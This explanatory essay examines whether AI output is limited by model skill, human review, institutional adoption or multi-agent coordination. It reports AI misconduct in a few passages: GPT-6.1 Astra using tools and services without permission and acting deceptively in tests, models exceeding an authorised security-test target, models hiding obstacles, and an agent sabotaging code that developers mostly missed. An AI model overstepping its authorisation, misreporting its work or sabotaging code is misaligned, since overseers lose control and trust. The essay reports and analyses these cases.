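In a 2025 essay, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that a major reason companies find it hard to get ordinary work out of language models is that the models don't improve with experience the way employees do. A new employee may be little help in the first month but very valuable after six. Patel compared using a model to teaching the saxophone to a series of students who each get one attempt. At the first mistake, the teacher sends the student away and writes down what went wrong, and the next student has to play from those notes. However good the notes become, nobody learns the saxophone, because no student gets to practise.

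The comparison fits models whose weights stay fixed while people use them. Patel accepted that models learn within a session, but he complained that they lose most of this understanding when the session ends, and that a written summary keeps only part of it.

Since then, models have become much better at learning within a task. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the nonprofit ARC Prize, puts an agent into an unfamiliar game without telling it the rules or the goal. People can solve essentially all of the games. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% when the software kept its reasoning between moves, and 62.7% under the standard rules, which delete that reasoning after every move. Both runs used the same weights, so the difference came entirely from what the model could remember. When its reasoning was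 kept, it also used fewer moves than a typical person on 96% of the levels.

Agents can also stay on track for much longer. Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a trial in which the model stayed coherent over billions of tokens in a single thread. That is more than a thousand times the one-million-token context of Claude Fable 5.1, so an agent working at this length almost certainly relies on summaries, notes or files for most of its earlier work. These agents get much further with notes than Patel expected, since he thought that notes, which were all his students had, would never be enough.

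Still, neither result shows that an agent gets better at a job over six months. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* mentions ARC Prize's warning that its games are closed puzzles in which the same move always has the same effect. An office is less predictable, and much of what an employee learns there is hard to write down. Epoch AI gave Fable 5.1 many examples of its house style and asked for a graphic. The model included so much information that its graphic was hard to read, while one of Epoch AI's designers made a clean, simple chart. Hong and colleagues found more generally that the models were weak at picking up a pattern from examples. A larger context would hold more examples, but the model would still have to identify what they have in common.

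### Judgement and guessing

Running a research project requires deciding what is worth doing before the results are known. METR's November update included tasks that call for such judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one task in which models designed new tests of AI ability, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

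These weaknesses may persist because of how developers train models. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. This works well in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer within seconds. But the value of a research direction may take years to become clear, so there is no quick score to train on.

Another part of good judgement is knowing when to say "I don't know". Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. On the other 40, one guesses wrongly every time, while the other says it doesn't know. Both know the same amount, but a user of the first would have to check every answer, because its wrong answers look like its right ones. In some jobs, a single bad guess spoils the whole piece of work. IBTimes UK describes a legal benchmark whose main measure gives zero to any submission with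 a material factual error, such as an invented citation.

### Whether the limit is temporary

Skill has risen so fast that many people expect this limit to disappear soon. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 15.8% in less than a year. In January 2026, Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a 50% time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, the estimate for Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, and she already thought her forecasts for software were much too conservative.

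OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) tracks how often agents complete tasks for the company's researchers without human help. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) gives the figures for March and October. The other results in the table come from OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, which compares the model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

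| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Research tasks of 2 to 4 hours completed without help | 23% | 46% |
| Research tasks of 4 to 8 hours completed without help | 13% | 35% |
| Score on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer | 65.7% | 72.6% |
| Went beyond the authorised target in a security test | 48% | 0% |

OpenAI acknowledges that some of the improvement on research tasks may come from researchers learning which tasks to hand over. Results for different tasks also differed widely from the average, with agents completing 79% of requests to monitor a training run but only 25% of requests to write software for inference. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that work that looks finished can still contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

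AI may now be speeding up its own improvement. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined this from inside the company. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. Anthropic removed from the published version most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the explanation properly.

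People who hold the skill view can accept all of this. A limit that will be gone in two years still determines what AI can do today, and a company that needs a finished floor plan this week can't use next year's model. They can also point out that progress has been uneven. Failures have shrunk most in work with a clear goal, such as writing and running code, operating a computer, and playing games. Mantell and Stewart report that in six months the best models went from struggling with the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning more than 90% of their runs at the basic difficulty.

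Models are still much weaker at research judgement. In November, METR's staff found none of the tests that models designed useful, and OpenAI's latest models had become less open about obstacles. OpenAI's researchers still complain that agents lack "research taste" and produce low-quality work that people have to review closely.

People still lead in research ideas, but there are early signs that this is changing. When OpenAI asked the researchers who ran the first stage of training for GPT-6 Astra where its central ideas had come from, they credited people with all of them. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released about two and a half months later, some said they had developed ideas in conversation with the company's coding agent, Codex. One credited it with key insights. Another had thought of the main idea alone, but it began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. The researchers who worked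 on later training and on safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named. One researcher in the survey had "no confidence" that people would keep their lead in ideas for much longer.

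## The case that the main limit is people and institutions

People who see people and institutions as the main limit think AI already produces more than people can check, approve or use. An agent's mistakes take up its users' time, but so does its correct work if somebody has to check it first. If this view is right, more chips or better models will mostly add to the backlog, as in a laboratory that collects ideas faster than it can test them.

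### How many agents one person can supervise

Suppose an agent works for an hour and a person then takes ten minutes to review the result. During those ten minutes the person's other agents keep running, so one person can keep about six agents busy, however many the hardware could run. In general,

agents running per person = running time per task ÷ human time per task

Besides the final review, human time includes writing the instructions, answering the agent's questions and remembering what the task was about. If these add five minutes per task, the number falls from six to four.

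Faster agents don't get around this. If each one finishes in 30 minutes instead of 60, the person can keep only three running and still gets through six results an hour. Output rises if each result takes less human time, or if some results need none at all. When a person has to look at only a share s of the results,

agents running per person = running time per task ÷ (s × human time per task)

| Running time per task | Human time per checked result | Share that a person checks | Agents running per person | Results per hour |
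|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 10 minutes | All | 6 | 6 |
| 30 minutes | 10 minutes | All | 3 | 6 |
| 8 hours | 40 minutes | All | 12 | 1.5 |
| 60 minutes | 10 minutes | 1 in 10 | 60 | 60 |

If a computer can do all the checking, s is zero and the ceiling disappears, which is one reason large teams of agents can write formal proofs. Someone still has to make sure that the theorem, or the set of tests for a program, expresses what people want, but only once, however many agents then work on the problem.

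Without such checks, even one agent can be too much to follow closely. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements in which coding agents write 34 to 47 tokens a second, while an adult reads about 5. People can supervise several agents only because they skip most of what the agents write.

In practice, developers run only a few agents at once. Long and colleagues interviewed 14 developers at Microsoft who often run agents in parallel, and eight typically ran three at a time. None had run more than eight in an ordinary setup, though one could send small, isolated problems to 20 agents in the cloud.

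In *Measuring AI Agent Concurrency*, the software analytics company Jellyfish looked at a much broader group, using 30 days of data from Claude Code. It found that 84% of users never had more than two sessions active at once, and only 4.7% reached four or more. In Tessl's *Why Developers Hit a Wall at 4 AI Agents* (2026), Jellyfish's head of research, Nicholas Arcolano, says even very experienced engineers can manage only about four agents at once. At four agents each, about 1,000 people would be needed to supervise the 4,100 agents that one rack of current chips can run.

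Attention may not explain all of this. Jellyfish suggests it as a hypothesis, and people might also run few agents because they have limited budgets or few suitable tasks. The data also leave out helper agents that a session starts by itself, so the true number of agents per person is higher.

Better tools can somewhat raise the number of agents a person can supervise. Long and colleagues gave 16 developers short coding tasks, with and without a program that helped plan the work and showed which agents needed attention. The developers finished 63% more tasks per minute with the program, and the number of agents they felt comfortable supervising rose from 2.6 to 4.0. But they didn't feel significantly more in control or better able to redirect an agent that was going wrong. The program made it easier to keep track of agents, but judging their work stayed about as hard.

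### METR's trials with experienced developers

If checking and correcting AI output takes long enough, a person may be better off without AI. METR ran a trial in early 2025 to test how AI affects working time. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes how 16 developers listed 246 real tasks from large software projects they had worked on for five years on average. METR randomly decided, for each task, whether the developer could use AI.

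The developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI. They had expected it to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards they believed the reduction had been 20%. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code.

Developers spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output. Even if this had required no time, their tasks would have taken roughly 8% longer than without AI, so checking explains only part of the slowdown. They also spent time writing prompts and waiting for answers. They knew their projects so well that AI had less to add, and Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to unfamiliar code or small new projects.

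The result is also out of date. In a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) collected data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers. For the ten developers who had taken part in the first trial, tasks took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the new recruits, tasks took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

METR considers these numbers unreliable and thinks the true gain was probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and 30 to 50% of those who did take part held back some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Developers often worked on something else while an agent ran, which made it hard to tell how long each task had taken.

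### What happens when code outgrows its reviewers

Programmers usually submit a change to shared software as a pull request, which someone else reviews before it becomes part of the program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to double their completed pull requests within a year. The company paid for AI tools with no limit on tokens.

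Developers reached the target after ten months. Between July 2025 and April 2026, the company's spending on Claude Code rose about 20-fold per developer, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold. Some of that spending replaced another tool, and the pull requests became larger. Even so, output grew far more slowly than token use, as you would expect if running capacity wasn't what limited the company's output.

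Total pull requests grew 3.1-fold from early 2025, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. The company dealt with the difference mainly by changing how it reviewed code.

| Share of pull requests with | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment by a person | 39% | 21% |
| A review by AI | 19% | 84% |

So human attention wasn't a fixed limit, because the company could use less of it on each change. He and his colleagues found no increase in the share of changes that developers later reversed, or in quick fixes after AI-written changes. These measures are coarse, as they acknowledge, and could miss security holes or code that will be hard to maintain in five years.

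Other studies give more reason to worry about quality. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) analysed 11,429 reviews of agents' code by 400 people. As reviewers gained experience with agents, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. Better code from newer agents probably doesn't explain the change, because approval rose with each reviewer's experience rather than with the date. Yet agents' code seems to need more discussion than human code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code went through 11.8% more rounds of review.

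Tired or trusting reviewers can miss a lot. Long and colleagues describe an experiment with more than 100 developers in which 94% failed to notice an agent's sabotage. When a monitor explicitly warned them, 56% still accepted the sabotaged code.

*The End of Code Review* (2026) concludes that people should largely stop reviewing AI-written code and leave it to other agents. It argues that human review can't keep up with the volume of code, so under time pressure it becomes a formality. Machine review would remove the queue, but it is only safe if the reviewing agents catch the important problems, so a company that adopts it relies more on the skill of its models.

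Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* (2026) describes staff and agents who share a workspace and have defined roles. Agents run tests or have a second agent check their work before a person sees it. One engineering leader taught the agents to treat human attention as scarce, so they collect their questions for a person to answer together and limit how many things each person sees at once. Engineers have let agents handle 500 bug fixes independently, but only after the agents had proved reliable on smaller jobs.

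Some people at Anthropic also have their agents do less in a day than the agents could, so that staff can keep up with reviewing the work. This admission is stronger evidence because Anthropic sells the product these people's teams use and has an interest in presenting those teams as a success.

### Why adoption may be slow

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change the economy slowly, even if its abilities improve quickly, because better models do not by themselves speed up the steps needed to put them to use. A new ability first has to become a product that works under ordinary conditions. Organisations then have to change how they work, train their staff and settle who is responsible when something goes wrong.

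AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* cites electric power, which took 40 years to replace steam in factories. Replacing a steam engine with an electric motor brought little benefit alone. The large gains came when owners put a small motor on each machine and rearranged the factory around the flow of work. On this view, a breakthrough may take especially long to spread because everything around it was built for earlier technology.

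He and colleagues found a similar pattern on a smaller scale. AI raised developers' output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, a gain too small to distinguish from no effect. The average developer's gain also kept growing for at least nine months after first use, even though the company wanted AI, had a clear target and paid for unlimited use. The models improved during the same months, so the study couldn't separate the effect of better models from that of people adapting to them.

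One objection is that digital tools spread much faster than electricity did. A factory owner had to buy motors, rewire the building and often rebuild it, while an office worker can open a website and start using AI within minutes. When a developer improves its model, every customer can have the new version the same day. In a 2026 survey that He and colleagues cite, over 70% of software developers reported using AI every day. At the company they studied, the share of pull requests it labelled AI-authored rose from near zero to about 90% by April 2026, mostly after the target was announced.

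This reply is convincing about how quickly people start to use AI, but less so about how quickly they reorganise their work around it. Jellyfish found that only 2.5% of companies ran large groups of agents, and even those had several agents active for only 14% of their working time. Software developers are also an easy case, since they already work on computers and can test much of what AI gives them. A hospital that wants AI to choose treatments needs evidence, new procedures and somebody to take responsibility for the outcome.

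AI as Normal Technology also mentions self-driving cars, which Waymo began testing on public roads more than 15 years ago. This is a weaker example than electricity, because the delay was partly due to the cars' lack of skill. For much of that time, they weren't good enough to drive without a person.

AI companies were turning customers away in 2026. If slow adoption were the main limit everywhere, they should have had spare hardware. A shortage can coexist with slow adoption because a small number of heavy users can exhaust the supply of tokens while most organisations have hardly begun. Heavy users who ran into Anthropic's caps were limited by running capacity, while a company with unlimited tokens and a growing pile of unreviewed code was limited by how much its people could review.

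### Permission to release a model

Sometimes a company finishes a working AI system but doesn't let anyone outside the company use it. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but decided against it in late September. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model fell short in staying within the scope of its authorisation and in how it reported its work to users, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* adds that in tests the model used external tools and services without permission and was more deceptive than its predecessors.

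Jain described a trade-off between staying within scope and "avoiding laziness", which means continuing to work when a task becomes difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI held back, was better at avoiding laziness than earlier models, and in that respect was more useful than the models OpenAI was already selling.

Neither more chips nor a robot body would have changed the result of the tests. Twice as many chips would have let OpenAI run more copies of a model it had decided not to offer, and a robot body would have given the model more ways to exceed its authority. OpenAI could have put the model into use at once by lowering its standard, but it kept the standard because of the harm such a model could do, so a binding limit is sometimes worth keeping.

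The delay was short. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, nearly two months after dropping the earlier version, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Customers could use GPT-6 Astra in the meantime, so they went some weeks without the improvements but kept access to AI. But OpenAI has slowed its work in other cases too. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that a model now has to pass a safety review before each new stage, from training to internal use to public release. The company acknowledges that its requirements slow releases and that it has also paused training.

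### Where this view meets the one about skill

Much of the evidence for this view also supports the view that skill is the main limit, since people check AI's work largely because it makes mistakes. Arcolano reports that developers merge about 80% of human pull requests but only about 60% of AI-generated ones. If the AI figure rose to 99%, many teams would soon stop reading every change. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of how it behaved, and would have released a better-behaved model.

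If skill is the limit, a model that suddenly stopped making mistakes should produce a jump in useful output, but if people are the limit, the rise should be only gradual, because nobody would know at first that the mistakes had stopped.

Checking whether an agent is reliable enough to act alone takes many hours of work. Suppose a company will let an agent act alone once it is 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 100 results are wrong. An agent with an error rate of exactly 1% would get 300 results in a row right about 5% of the time, since 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. The company therefore has to check about 300 results and find no errors, which takes 50 hours at ten minutes each. For an error rate below 1 in 1,000, it has to check about 3,000 results, which takes 500 hours. Anthropic advises its customers to test tasks again as models change, and new models now appear every few months, so the company has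 to repeat some of this checking each time.

Some human work would remain even with a perfect model that everyone trusted. At Anthropic, people still set each team's long-term goal, and agents bring them the decisions that involve hard trade-offs. Making fewer errors isn't enough for a model to take over this work, because the people involved may want different things and have to decide which to pursue.

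## Whether more agents on one problem achieve more

Extra copies of an AI get more done when there are many separate tasks. A company with one hard problem can instead have every copy attempt the whole problem, or have a team of agents divide the work. If either method solves problems that one copy can't, then the number of copies that can run at once limits which problems AI can solve, as well as how much work it can do.

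Repeated attempts solve more problems if the model has some chance of success and someone can recognise a good answer. Teams of agents save time on work they can divide, and in 2026 teams of a thousand or more finished some remarkable projects. But those teams also had better models than earlier teams had, and some could build on earlier results, so the number of agents explains only part of their success.

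### Repeated attempts

Suppose a model has probability p of solving a problem each time it tries, and one attempt doesn't affect another. The chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)ᵏ, so

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each independent attempt has a 5% chance of success, 20 attempts produce at least one success 64% of the time, and 60 attempts do so 95% of the time.

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
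|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

As with GPT-6.2 Astra's score on financial questions, an average doesn't show how much repeated attempts will help. A model that solves 10% of a set of problems at the first attempt would solve 88% within 20 attempts if all the problems were equally hard, but still only 10% if it always failed the same ones.

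In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown, Juravsky and colleagues tested how much repeated attempts at the same problem help. An open-weight coding model from DeepSeek fixed 15.9% of a set of real software bugs with one attempt at each, and 56% with 250. If every bug had been equally hard, 250 attempts would have fixed practically all of them, so the model must have had little or no chance of fixing many of the remaining 44%.

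That experiment counted a bug as fixed if any of the 250 attempts passed the software's tests. Without tests, somebody would have had to find the good fix among hundreds of bad ones, and picking at random would have been no better than a single attempt. Repeated attempts therefore help most with work like formal proofs and least with work like product design, where a person has to look at every version.

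Copies can also vote on an answer when no test exists. *Shattering the Illusion* (2025) describes MAKER, a system from the IT company Cognizant and the University of Texas at Austin. MAKER splits a long task into single decisions and has several copies make each one. It discards answers that show signs of confusion, such as excessive length, and accepts the first answer to lead every other by a set number of votes. It completed a task of more than a million steps this way without an error.

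Suppose each copy is right 99% of the time at each step, and the copies that are wrong all give the same wrong answer. One copy alone would almost certainly make an error within a million steps. If the copies vote and an answer needs a four-vote lead to win, a wrong answer wins only about once in 100 million steps, because (0.01/0.99)⁴ ≈ 10⁻⁸. The system would then finish a million steps without error about 99% of the time, using just over four attempts per step.

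This calculation assumes that the copies make their mistakes independently, and copies of one model often don't. In an experiment from Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 18 of 30 agents that started work at the same time gave their branch of a software project the same name. In another, agents could build anything impressive, and more than half chose one of two kinds of program. Agents with similar projects had similar failures. Thirty such attempts count as fewer than 30 independent attempts in the formula, and if most copies make the same mistake, a vote among them will pick the wrong answer.

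An operator can force some variety by giving agents opposing goals. In September 2026, OpenAI's agents tried to settle whether the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, always have smooth solutions. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company asked some groups of agents to prove that the equations do and others to prove that they don't, which it could do without knowing which proof was impossible.

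### Dividing one task

A team can't finish sooner than the part of the work that has to happen in sequence. Lin, Pao and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Native Computing Architecture*, borrow Amdahl's law, a rule about computer processors, as a rough guide for AI agents. It gives the speed-up S from using n agents:

S = 1/((1 − p) + p/n)

Here p is the share of the work that the agents can divide, not the chance of success. Suppose one agent would need 100 hours for a task, and a team could divide 95 of them, so p is 0.95. With 1,000 agents, those 95 hours shrink to about six minutes, but the other five hours remain. The team is therefore about 19.6 times as fast as one agent, and adding more agents can't make it more than 20 times as fast.

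Amdahl's law leaves out the time that agents spend on coordination, such as reading messages, waiting for one another and resolving conflicting changes. In a team of n agents there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs that might need to communicate, which is 45 pairs for 10 agents and 499,500 for 1,000. Most pairs will never need to, so a milder assumption is that each agent adds three minutes (0.05 hours) to the whole project:

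time = 5 + 95/n + 0.05n hours

| Agents | Speed-up without coordination costs | Speed-up with three minutes per agent |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 6.7 |
| 44 | 14.0 | 10.7 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 9.1 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 1.8 |

In this invented case, the fastest team has 44 agents, and a team of 1,000 is barely faster than one agent. If better tools cut the overhead per agent from three minutes to two seconds, the fastest team would have more than 400 agents and would be about 18 times as fast as one agent. So an operator whose agents often interfere with one another may gain more from a good system for sharing work than from more agents.

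Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, summarises both effects with a single exponent, according to Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next "scaling law"*. He estimates it at 0.5 to 0.7 for teams of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, about the same as economists find for teams of people. At those values, 100 agents would work 10 to 25 times as fast as one and use four to ten times as much agent time.

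### Small teams with small budgets

A team may beat a single agent simply because it uses more computing power. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) removed this advantage in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* by giving teams and single agents the same prompts, tools and budget, which averaged 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial. A single agent could take more turns to make up for having no teammates.

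In the latest version of the study, they tested 260 combinations of model, team structure and task. The nine models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the strongest were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The teams had one of four structures:

- In an independent team, the agents had no contact, and the system joined their answers together without checking them.
- In a centralized team, a lead agent assigned the work and checked the results.
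- In a decentralized team, all the agents debated with one another until they agreed.
- In a hybrid team, the agents had a lead and could also talk among themselves.

The table gives the highest and lowest team results, relative to a single agent, that Kim and colleagues report for each kind of task. For example, +81% means the success rate rose from 35% to 63%.

| Task | Success rate of a single agent | Highest change for a team | Lowest change for a team |
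|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% (centralized) | +57% (independent) |
| Web research | 32% | +9% (decentralized) | −35% (independent) |
| Everyday business tasks | 63% | +6% (decentralized) | −11% (independent) |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | +2% (independent) | −19% (centralized) |
| Fixing software bugs | 52% | −2% (hybrid) | −15% (independent) |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | −39% (hybrid) | −70% (independent) |

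Averaged over all tasks and structures, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents. The variation around that average matters more, and it seems to depend mainly on how well each task divides. When a team analyses a company, one agent can read its regulatory filings while others follow the news and study its operations, and the lead agent then combines their findings. To build a wall in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the blocks into place and crafted the wall. A team gave one agent the recipe, another the inventory and a third the crafting. Only the crafting job was necessary, and the team used much of its budget on messages.

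Kim and colleagues also found that teams tend to do worse than a single agent once the single agent succeeds more than 45% of the time. The team then has little room to improve on the single agent, but coordination takes as much work as before. This threshold is only a rough guide. The evidence for it weakens once the analysis accounts for there being only six sets of tasks. On the business tasks, the single agent's success rate was well above the threshold, yet one kind of team still did slightly better. On the command-line tasks, its success rate was below the threshold, yet teams gained almost nothing.

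The study is best known for suggesting a ceiling of three or four agents. Kim and colleagues fitted a curve to the number of turns a team takes before it finishes:

turns = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

By this formula, 4 agents need about 36 turns and 10 agents about 157, whereas a single agent in the study needed about 7. A team of 10 sharing 4,800 tokens would have about 30 tokens per turn, enough for a sentence or two. Kim and colleagues conclude that beyond three or four agents, each one has too few tokens left to reason with.

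This ceiling depends on the budget, so it can't be a general limit on teams. A team with a thousand times as many tokens could hold the same discussions and still have plenty left for the work. Even with small budgets, the ceiling didn't apply to every model. In tests of teams of up to nine agents on two Google models, the weaker one, Gemini 2.0 Flash, did best with seven.

In a more recent study of web development, *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) had teams of 1 to 32 agents, all running a version of Kimi K2, build eight web applications, including an online shop and a library system. The number of tokens per agent was lowest at around eight agents and then rose, while the total kept growing with team size. This seems to favour teams of eight, but it measures token use rather than how much the teams achieved.

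Tokens per agent are a poor measure of efficiency when every team builds the same thing. If one agent used 100,000 tokens and each of eight agents used 50,000, the figure per agent would halve, but the application would take four times as many tokens to build. This part of the study didn't measure whether larger teams built better applications or finished sooner. In a separate test, Wu and colleagues gave agents fixed roles and routed most communication through a coordinator. These teams were similar to other team designs in quality and token use but took longer.

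### How larger teams fail

Coordination failures are common even in small teams of agents. *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes a 2025 study that found 14 kinds of failure in 1,600 recorded runs. In experiments with larger teams that Anthropic published in August 2026, the results depended heavily on whether the agents needed one another's work.

More agents hardly achieved more when the task was finding security flaws. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to search 15 open-source software projects. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which were real and new. Running on Claude Mythos Preview, the team found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens. Agents that each searched an assigned area without communicating found 21 using 6.5 million.

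That makes the team look three times as efficient per token, but about half the flaws it found were in parts of the code that the separate agents weren't searching. Anthropic considers the two methods roughly equal per token in the areas that both searched. The two methods had only 12 findings in common, so they complemented each other. The team found new flaws at a steady rate throughout its run, and its agents built tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw.

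Anthropic then had teams of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building an online fantasy game, where each agent's code has to work with everyone else's. With two models from early 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the share of changes that made it into the shared program fell steeply as the team grew. Teams of 80 proposed 876 changes with Sonnet 4.6 and 980 with Opus 4.6, but completed few of them. Many of the changes conflicted, and the agents abandoned them.

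Agents on newer models merged most of their changes. Those on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicts largely by keeping to their own files. Only those on Sonnet 5 often worked on shared files and still merged most changes. None of the resulting games was good, whether or not Anthropic assigned roles or put one agent in charge. They didn't run at human speed and were hard to understand and learn.

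A team can also do worse than one agent because each member has only part of the information. Anthropic had groups of four agents choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, while facts that only one of them knew favoured the right one. Groups running on Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups on other models only 17 to 36%. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time.

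Agents sometimes interfered with one another. In a test where they had to share a system for running jobs and couldn't coordinate, they sent it constant automatic requests, as often as 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117.

### Two proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem

In 1995, Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. In August 2026, dozens of agents at Anthropic wrote a computer-checkable version of the proof in Lean. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reports that a later team of 1,000 agents repeated the work much faster.

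| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Dozens | 1,000 |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Output tokens | About 6 billion | About 2 billion |
| Length of the proof | 13 million lines | About one seventh as long |
| Model | Similar to Claude Fable 5.1 | Early version of Claude Fable 5.2 |
| Shared tools | Prove2Me, a platform for formal mathematics | Ordinary database and version control |
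| Direction by a person | One researcher | None, apart from the initial instructions |
| Results from the earlier run | None | 47 proved lemmas |

The second run was about nine times as fast. Its larger team wrote about three times as many tokens an hour as the first team and needed a third as many in total. Having more agents can explain why it wrote faster, though one might expect an increase from dozens to 1,000 to more than triple the speed. It doesn't explain why the team needed fewer tokens, since a larger team normally needs more for coordination. A better model and the 47 lemmas are more likely reasons. The team also started with a list of 59 intermediate results leading to the theorem, so it didn't have to work out the whole route.

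A run of the new model with a few dozen agents on the same 47 lemmas would separate these causes, but Anthropic hasn't published one. Cost is one likely obstacle. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* calculates that the first run would have cost $300,000 at Fable 5.1's price for output tokens.

The first project also shows that the tools agents use can matter more than the number of agents. Its early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. The agents succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a shared map of which statements depend on which. According to DAPLab (2026), a Columbia University group, agents can also use it to find and reuse results instead of proving them again. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *LeanMarathon*, describe similar trouble in other long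 proofs, where statements drift from their intended meaning and a repair in one place breaks something far away. They also keep the plan and the current state of the proof in one shared record.

In the second run, the agents built such a record themselves. According to a Russian news report, *Anthropic заставила 1000 ИИ-агентов самостоятельно восстановить доказательство теоремы Ферма за 28,7 часа* (2026), the lead agent took ten minutes to set up five database tables for assigning tasks, sharing notes and recording finished work. It first divided the statements among groups of 16 or 17 agents. After about half an hour, it set aside 47 statements that its helpers considered too hard for the time available and moved nearly all the agents to the remaining 10. They proved those in about 70 minutes, then returned to the harder ones.

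The hardest part was the Langlands–Tunnell theorem, on which Wiles's proof relies. One agent had estimated a less than 1% chance of finishing it. The lead eventually assigned about 750 helpers to it, and they split it into 2,418 smaller tasks, up to ten levels deep. They finished after 28.4 hours, and Lean confirmed the whole proof 18 minutes later.

This worked because mathematicians can use a statement before anyone has proved it. Once one agent has stated a lemma precisely, a second can prove it while a third uses it to prove something else. Lean checks each piece separately, so nobody has to understand all the pieces. The share of the work that a team can divide can also grow during a project. The agents kept finding new ways to split the Langlands–Tunnell theorem, so 750 of them could work on what began as a single task.

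### Speed and capability

Amdahl's law gives how much sooner a team of agents will finish a task, assuming one agent would eventually finish it alone. If that assumption always holds, adding agents makes AI faster but not more capable.

Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5.5 mostly fit this pattern, according to Understanding AI. Going from 1 agent to 10 produced the largest gain. A team of 100 did far better than teams of 10 or 30 when all had two hours, but the smaller teams caught up when they had more time.

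There is also some evidence that teams of agents can do more than a single agent. In a September 2026 paper, researchers at Microsoft and the University of California, Berkeley, found that teams scored higher on some tests even when the single agent had plenty of time and resources. One task was possible only for the team. Teams helped most on long tasks where the agents could check their progress. The paper covers only a few examples, so it is too early to say how general these results are.

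OpenAI used about 10,000 agents to solve an open problem about the Navier–Stokes equations. In 88 hours, using 130 billion output tokens, the agents proved that a fluid that starts out smooth can reach unlimited speeds in a finite time under certain conditions. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the effort cost millions of dollars.

The agents communicated sparingly. They sent 2.7 million messages, about three per agent per hour, or one for every 48,000 tokens they wrote. In the small-budget experiments by Kim and colleagues, communicating teams sent a message every two to four turns.

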